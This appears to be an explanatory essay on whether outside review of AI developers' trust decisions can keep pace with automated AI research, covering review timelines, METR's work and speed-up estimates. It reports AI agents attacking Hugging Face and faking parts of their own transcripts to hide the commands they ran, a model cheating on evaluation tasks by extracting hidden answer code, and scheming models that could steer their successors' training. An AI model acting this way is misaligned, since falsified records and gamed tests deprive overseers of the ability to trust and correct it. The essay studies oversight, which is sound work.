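# Whether external review of AI trustworthiness can keep pace with fast automated research

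## What does it mean to say that outside review would be too slow?

AI developers increasingly use their AI systems to do AI research, including research on whether AI systems are safe. At some point a developer may make a trust decision, which is a decision to rely on an AI system's work or judgement on safety questions instead of having humans check it. In an external review, people the developer neither employs nor controls examine a trust decision and the evidence for it. Advocates of external review hold that no company should make such decisions alone. One reply is that AI will speed up research so much that outside reviewers could not keep pace.

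Automated research means AI research in which AI systems do most of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, much of the work at an AI company is repetitive, with staff adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing model outputs. Many copies of a program can do this work at once. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system that matched them. No company is known to have got that far. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of September 2026, cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI systems completed 26% of its internal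 research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

Automated research could start recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio's sceptical 2026 essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its successor with no human involved. "Full" recursive self-improvement is a better name for that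 extreme, since the loop can run while people still take part. Whether the loop leads to very rapid progress is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that the loop is real but denies that it produces a sudden take-off.

Much of this happens through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's report on a study by METR, a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Such models matter to safety even before release. Sarma and colleagues point out that they hold insider-level access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development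 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that external observers struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the companies.

### A laboratory that wants its model to be the judge

Suppose a laboratory has just trained a new model and must choose an alignment method for the next one, meaning a way to get it to pursue what its developers intend. The laboratory has 1,000 candidate methods, most of them small variations. Until now, people have read the experiments on each candidate and decided which ones worked. The new model can do this for all 1,000 in a weekend, so the laboratory wants it to judge the candidates while people check a random sample of 50 verdicts. The laboratory will use the winning method to train the next model, which may well judge the candidates in the following round.

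The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the model gets ten of the 1,000 verdicts wrong. A random sample of 50 will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Even when the sample includes a wrong verdict, reviewers may not recognise it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from an AI safety non-profit, describes the work at issue as open-ended and conceptually confusing, with poor feedback, so that people cannot check the output effectively. A model might do such work badly because it lacks the judgement. It might also be scheming (pursuing hidden aims of its own) and favour methods that would preserve those aims in its successor. Spot checks are better at catching random slips than at catching either of these problems.

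The example is close to what companies plan. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI systems to do most of the work of developing better ones, with people eventually reading results and reviewing reports. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution along the way. Redwood Research uses "full deference" for the final stage, where people trust the AI systems with everything and could not contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. The laboratory above defers on only one kind of task. According to the post, such limited deference will probably be important well before full deference.

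The objection to letting the laboratory decide alone is that it designed the check, holds the evidence and benefits from a favourable answer, while other people bear much of the harm from a mistake. An article in Fortune (2026) compares this with other industries, where Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly and drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. There is some evidence that outside reviewers catch problems that insiders let through. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. The conclusion could still be true, so METR's finding is evidence about the company's reasoning more than about the danger.

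### The reply, premise by premise

Put in order, the reply runs like this:

1. Automated research will be fast. Work that used to take years will take months.
2. External review takes a fixed amount of human time. People have to gain access, read, interview, test, argue and write, and none of that gets quicker because the research did.
3. So a review either ends after the research has moved on or holds the research up until it ends.
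4. Both outcomes are bad enough that the developer should make the trust decision alone.

The argument depends on two quantities. Review lag is the calendar time from a request for review to a usable finding. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI research proceeds than it would if AI did none of it. Multiplying the two gives the amount of ordinary research that is done during a review. If the lag is three months and the speed-up is four, that is a year's worth. Companies have begun to track the speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation plausibly accounts for the difference.

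The best defence of premise 2 is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The compression matters because people and their institutions do not speed up with the technology. The effect is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar complaint about legislatures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's blog post, says that human review is already too slow for most of the work machines do.

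None of these arguments establishes step 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that societies should prepare their institutions early, and they list the concentration of power in a single company among the dangers. Amodei wants mandatory testing by third parties. Redwood Research comes closest, holding that full deference is probably the best strategy available to a developer that is in a great rush and cannot buy more time. But the post calls buying time highly preferable and does not argue for keeping outsiders away. The reply therefore combines premises that have serious defenders with a conclusion that needs its own argument.

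Premise 2 concerns human time, and the laboratory's own safety team reads no faster than an outside one. If human time makes external review too slow, it makes the company's internal checks too slow as well, leaving only the model's own word. Someone making the reply may not want to accept that consequence. Most existing governance frameworks assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene, as The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes, and the premise undermines that assumption. Even people who think the alarm about recursive self-improvement is overdone tend not to support removing human checks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Outsiders add to the delay by negotiating access, learning unfamiliar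 systems and settling what they may publish, but better arrangements could shorten that part.

### Late findings and costly waiting

Step 3 joins two claims with "or", and the reply is much easier to assess if they are separated. The first is that findings go out of date before they arrive. The second is that waiting for them does too much harm, because research time is lost and rivals who do not wait get ahead. Which claim applies depends on what the review can do.

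A gate is a review that the developer must pass before continuing. Any other review only reports its findings. Suppose the laboratory in the example faces a review that only reports and takes three months, and the model starts judging on the first day. By the time the reviewers find that the model cannot tell honest behaviour from well-hidden deception, the model has long since picked a method, and the laboratory has used that method to train a successor. The review did not delay the work, but its finding came too late to prevent the mistake.

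With a gate, the model does not judge methods until the reviewers approve it. Their finding then applies to the model the laboratory still proposes to use, so it cannot be out of date in the way that matters most. But the laboratory has spent three months judging methods by hand, and the greater the research speed-up it hoped for, the more potential progress it has lost by waiting.

The gate does not entirely solve the problem of late findings. Unless it also covers other work, the laboratory can train a better model while it waits, and the approval then applies to a judge that nobody wants any more. Still, someone who replies that review would be too slow cannot press both claims at full strength against the same design. They have to show that the wait does more harm than the review does good if the design is a gate, or that late findings are useless if it is a report. The second claim is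 often false, since a late finding can still lead a developer to withdraw a model or retrain its successor.

METR's outside review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time the public learned that the models might have crossed it, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. A report's usefulness also depends on what its readers can see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

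### Where the gate would stand

Proposals for outside sign-off on rapid AI self-improvement already exist. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes that a responsible third party sign off on high-stakes decisions, "including any decision to rapidly improve AI capabilities". It sets the danger line at AI that could triple a company's pace of software progress. A company whose pace doubled would have to pause unless it had protective measures, including outside sign-off. The note's case for sign-off is that a company with such AI will face many consequential decisions and should make them responsibly, and that rival companies will take fewer risks if they can see that nobody is racing ahead. An undated set of slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, makes the same proposal and adds that it would be illegitimate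 for one company to gain so much power.

Other authors would place the check at a different stage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) envisages a single project to build human-level AI, under a board that Congress would authorize to approve or refuse the training of new models. GovAI, whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, asks policymakers to set safety requirements for continued development and limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei would let the government block a model's release after third-party tests for four risks, one of which is automated research.

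The gate's position matters a good deal for the laboratory in the example. A gate on public release would never apply to it, because the laboratory need not release the model that does the judging. A gate on training new models would come after the judge had picked a method but before the successor existed. Only a gate on internal deployment, or on the trust decision, would come before the judging starts.

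Forethought's research note suggests that faster progress may call for a quicker and more regular way of getting outside oversight, which amounts to denying that premise 2 has to hold. Options include an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff, systems and records, and a standing review body, a permanent group with members, funds, access and authority in place before any case arrives. Developers can also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A Redwood Research post describes requiring something like a safety case before further capabilities advances as ideal but unlikely in practice. A sign-off deadline limits the delay a gate can cause by setting a maximum time for reviewers to decide. A waiting period sets a minimum time before a developer may take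 a step, which makes sense only if some delay is worth having.

### Models date faster than companies

How soon a finding goes out of date also depends on what the reviewers examined. If they examined whether one model's verdicts as a judge are reliable, the finding will soon be out of date. New models used to come every six to nine months and then every three to four, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, and automated research could bring noticeably better ones every month or two. If a laboratory replaces its judge that often, it needs a new review each time or a good argument that the old finding still applies.

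Reviewers can instead examine the training process: the data, the grading, and the tests a model must pass before acting as a judge. Their findings apply to every model the process produces, so they stay useful for longer. They will still go out of date, because automated research is meant to improve the process. They are also weaker evidence about any particular model, since a sound process can still produce a bad judge.

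A company's practices change more slowly. Reviewers of the laboratory would ask who may overrule the model, how many verdicts people check and what happens after a check fails. Leicht, who argues for permanent oversight of AI laboratories as entities, thinks many of the worst risks come from institutional dynamics that are hard to reduce to questions about single models. But practices can become inadequate without changing. Checking 50 verdicts in 1,000 may be enough while people can recognise a wrong verdict, and close to worthless once they cannot follow the model's reasoning. Approval of the laboratory's practices should therefore lapse when its models reach a stated level of capability, even if the practices have not changed.

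## How long does outside review of an AI developer take today?

In 2026, outside reviewers had as little as six days with a new model and as much as eleven weeks with a developer's internal data. The public usually waited longer for the findings, because the reviewers still had to write them up and the developer had to check the text for confidential material.

METR's Frontier Risk Report had the broadest scope. It examined the risk that companies lose control of the AI agents working inside them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and shared unpublished information about how staff used them. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, testing the software that monitors its agents. The review ran in February and March, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of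 loss of control*, and the report came out on 19 May.

The best-documented review followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the company in July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then investigated from inside OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a date for almost every stage of the work.

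Two other reviews took place shortly before a release. METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and published on the day OpenAI launched it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, examined a later OpenAI model, Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports, based on SecureBio's disclosure, that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four (six calendar days). SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment.

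Anthropic had two reviews in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research went much deeper. Anthropic supplied internal data for about eleven weeks and let METR interview staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

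| Review (all dates 2026) | Request or incident | Access began | Work ended | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | – | February | March | 19 May |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 26 June |
| Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face attack | Attack 11–13 July; terms agreed 29 July | 29 July | 16 August (last day on site) | 26 August |
| SecureBio, Astra | – | – | Six calendar days after access began | – |
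| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic's risk report | Report of August | – | – | 20 October |
| METR, research speed at Anthropic | "Earlier in the year" | Mid-August | Late October | 5 November |

The table's first column is the least reliable. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says only that the process with METR began "earlier in the year", and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no start date. Since review lag runs from the request, the true lags are longer than the table shows, perhaps by months for Anthropic.

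The length of a review also doesn't track the amount of work involved. Jurkovic and colleagues had one document to read, yet their review came out seven weeks after the end of August. METR's review of a section of the February edition came out nearly ten weeks after the end of that month, going by the 8 May date in METR's *Featured Research*. The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, although it involved over a thousand very long transcripts. It concerned a live incident, and OpenAI staff made time for it at short notice.

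### The launch date as a deadline

When a review comes just before a release, the launch schedule determines how long it can last. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same date as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safeguards. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate Astra.

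SecureBio's four days are therefore better evidence of who sets the terms than of how quickly a competent review can be done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it.

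METR now schedules some of its reviews independently of model launches. Since 2023 it has published evaluations of one or two models at a time. In 2026 it added assessments of how companies use AI internally, one in February and March and another from August to October. METR argues that these assessments can be done periodically, and that this is a more promising way to assess misalignment than studying a single model at its public release. A periodic review need not finish before a launch, and it can cover models that a company has not released.

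### Where four weeks went in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed terms on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was still working out what had happened during that time, so negotiation can't account for the whole delay. The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, which probably made them easier to agree on, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also chose the dates the reviewers could examine. Nobody asked the reviewers to find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

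The reviewers started that evening with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate. They asked for more, and during the two-day visit OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. The reviewers submitted a first draft on 1 August, in which they warned that they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

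On 3 August the reviewers proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the full data would have taken substantial extra time. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the reviewers found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts and shared them during the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. With these, the reviewers had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

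The right data arrived 12 days after the first detailed proposal, a wait twice as long as the reviewers' time on site. The delay was partly technical, because OpenAI had to identify which of tens of thousands of agents had taken part and retrieve their records. The decision on 3 August to publish sooner with less also contributed.

The reviewers did not learn until their third visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. They found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small tests of the technique, but a review that ended on 6 August would have relied on the transcripts without knowing that agents could falsify them.

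Checking the drafts also took OpenAI longer than the visits lasted. By Wijk and colleagues' dates, OpenAI had the text for roughly ten of the 28 days between agreement and publication, spread over four rounds. The longest round took five days, including time to repeat the reviewers' analysis and gather more transcripts. The later rounds were more purely editorial. Of the ten days between the last visit and publication, the reviewers spent about four writing and revising, OpenAI had the draft for another four, and two more passed before the reviewers and OpenAI published their separate reports on the same day.

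Confidentiality affected the content of the public report as well as the timetable. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They stand by their conclusions, but say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting.

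The lag depended on who needed the finding. OpenAI had a tentative draft three days after the work began and a much fuller one on 7 August, while everyone else waited until 26 August. If a decision had been waiting on the review, the reviewers could have given their verdict as soon as they reached it and argued about the wording afterwards. Outsiders would have had to take the verdict on trust until the report appeared.

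### When more testing time does not help

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks, a problem that a longer test would not have solved. METR was using software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any public model evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

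The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. When METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When it excluded them, the time horizon was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Running the same tasks for another month would have narrowed the intervals but would not have settled how to count the cheating.

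METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. That judgement may well be right, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under review.

No amount of time would have let METR determine, under the arrangement it had, whether training had taught a model to stop misbehaving or only to hide misbehaviour from the systems that monitor it. METR considers this impossible to tell from a traditional evaluation before release, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is one of the most important things to know when deciding whether to trust a model, and reviewers who can only query the finished model could not settle it even with AEF-1's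 20 business days.

Some preparation carries over from one review to the next. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report, which presumably saved both organizations time, although METR does not say how much.

### Bargaining over access and publication

METR needed agreements with four competing companies before it could begin the Frontier Risk Report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, worked on the project's structure and the negotiations. The arrangement provided for technical access, a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post that campaigns for mandatory evaluation, the companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own appendices, and any of them could withdraw without the public learning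 that it had taken part. It is not clear how long the negotiations took, and the seven weeks between the end of March and publication included writing as well as company checks.

A dispute in October 2026 better shows how long bargaining can last. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluators to be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports.

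It took 33 days to get from the promise to workable terms. The first and last dates are public, but the dates in between come from anonymous sources. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions with evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Neither reply changes the first or last date.

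The companies feared that reviewers working on their premises could carry trade secrets to a rival, since the information needed to judge a model's risks is often information a rival would want. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make reviewers harder to find in a field that has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

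Anthropic does not give every evaluator the terms it gave METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle may publish without approval, while those at the bottom, including SecureBio, need the company's permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until it has a working relationship with them. METR had been evaluating Anthropic's models since 2023, so a newcomer might need longer than 33 days to get the same freedom. But once the parties have written such a contract, they can reuse it, so a second review should not need another month.

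Negotiations over publication don't have to stop a review. METR kept analysing Anthropic's data throughout the October dispute, under an older arrangement that let the company redact any non-public information. McCandlish conceded that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Other reviews went more smoothly. Anthropic had the power to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but made no redactions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, with an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions.

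### How long developers take over their own checks

Developers' own published checks are not much faster. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and strengthening them before launch, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, so Anthropic needed at least two weeks to produce its own account of them. METR published first on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That day, McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks."

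These comparisons favour outside review more than they should. OpenAI's weeks of testing dealt largely with misuse by customers and came before a preview for selected partners. A company can also decide what to do with a model long before it finishes writing a public risk report. For a trust decision, outside review should be compared with the checks a developer makes before its own staff put a new model to work. At that point outsiders have no launch date to work towards, and no law requires the company to wait for them. If the developer allows a day for that decision, even the four-week Hugging Face investigation would have delayed it by most of a month.

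## How far would automated research move during a review?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If research goes s times faster than it did while that trend formed, then during a review lasting T years the best score rises by

15 × s × T points.

Suppose reviewers judge that a finding about one model still holds for models up to three points better. Research passes that limit after 3 ÷ (15 × s) years. The table gives that time for four values of s, along with the progress made during reviews of four and eleven weeks. The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, and METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data.

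| Further speed-up (s) | Time to gain three points | Points gained in four weeks | Points gained in eleven weeks | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 days | 1.2 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 2 | 37 days | 2.3 | 6.3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 days | 5.8 | 15.8 | 75 |
| 10 | 7 days | 11.5 | 31.6 | 150 |

The three-point tolerance is arbitrary, but it can be compared with how often the leading model changes. By Epoch's count, the median time between changes was about seven weeks up to June 2026. At 15 points a year, the index gains about two points in that time, so a finding with a three-point tolerance would typically still hold after one change of leader but not after two.

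### What the formula assumes

The baseline includes some help from AI, because researchers were using AI tools during the period the trend covers. An s of 2 therefore means twice the recent pace, not twice the pace of people working without AI. Putting the full speed-up over unaided research into the formula would count some of AI's contribution twice.

The index is also a rough measure, especially for the best models, which are the ones that matter here. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example from METR's time horizon, a related measure. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its abilities. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a different unit, effective compute, defined as the factor by which a team would have had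 to increase its computing power to match a newer model using the older model's methods, with about three months to adapt them. This unit puts bigger training runs and better methods on one scale, but it requires an estimate of what that hypothetical team would have achieved.

Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to any of these numbers. A model might gain three points through better mathematics and be no harder to supervise, while another that gains only one point might start to recognise when it is being tested, which could immediately invalidate the reviewers' evidence.

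Finally, the formula holds s constant during the review, which makes little difference for a short review but is misleading for a long one. If research started at twice the baseline pace and the pace doubled every six months, it would advance about 7.4 points during an eleven-week review instead of 6.3, but 65 points over a year instead of 30.

### The pace at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

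In its study of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News reports that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the earlier 1.7 because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The increase therefore doesn't mean that research sped up between the two publications.

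METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than the statistical interval. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At those two rates, the formula gives 56 and 24 days to gain three points.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though Infobae stresses how uncertain METR is about that number. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7. On these central figures METR and Anthropic hardly disagree, since 1.7 is also short of a doubling. But METR's range of uncertainty extends well beyond 2, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already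 crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. How soon a finding goes out of date depends on the total pace of research, whatever the cause.

The estimate could be too high. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR warned that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, rather than messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. The estimate could be too low if companies automate more of the research and progress accelerates again.

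Outsiders who follow only released models see much less of this. Zvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Epoch's index of public models shows no doubling either. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Todd could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that a model carries out independently, while advances in mathematics drive the top of Epoch's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because coding skills matter more for a feedback loop in research. Anthropic's index also deserves more weight in a trust decision, because the laboratory will probably want its newest internal model as the judge, which makes the internal pace the relevant one.

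METR had unusually good access for its study, including about 15 interviews, internal surveys, records of computing use and scores for unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic refused a small number of requests. Anthropic redacted so much that outsiders cannot reproduce the main judgement. The study also covers only one company. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November, but according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, their work concerns preventing and catching bad behaviour by models, so it may not produce a comparable measurement.

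### Faster staff and faster research

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR's figure for the company. In informal polls in October, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

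Some of the scepticism predates the polls. In April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tried to clarify what the claim would mean. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic's AI systems would be as useful to it as having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post says a gain of that size is very unlikely.

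Evidence from code suggests a smaller but still substantial effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI systems write longer or poorer code. Others at METR disagree with him, and no other person checked the mathematics, though an AI system did.

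Even if Kwa is right, research would not necessarily go twice as fast. Someone who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the computers to run it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Whitfill and Wu, who argue that computing power and mental labour are complements in experiments on the most advanced models, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

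Research can speed up, though, before AI systems can do everything. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In the November study, Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

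### Could the pace reach five or ten times the baseline?

An s of five or more would probably require people to drop out of most of the research process. In August, AI systems handled 26% of Anthropic's research work. If they did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI systems would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times as fast, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. The real relationship is messier, because AI also helps with the work that people still do.

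Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on two opposing effects, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares in an economic model. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same computers, which allows recursive self-improvement, but the easy improvements run out. If doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before, and if it less than doubles efficiency, the process slows down.

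To decide which is likelier, Forethought compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. By one estimate, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months. By another, the cost efficiency of running them doubled about every four. Forethought settled on roughly six months for both. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which is enough for acceleration in its model. The first systems able to automate all AI research might then produce far better ones within months without additional hardware.

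Forethought extrapolates a long way from its data. The data come from years when people did the research and the supply of computing power was growing, but Forethought applies them to a period when AI does the research and the supply of computing power is fixed. Forethought names two obstacles: limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. It answers that better algorithms would make experiments and training runs faster and reduce the computing power they need. Algorithms have brought such gains before, but the gains would have to continue at a much higher rate.

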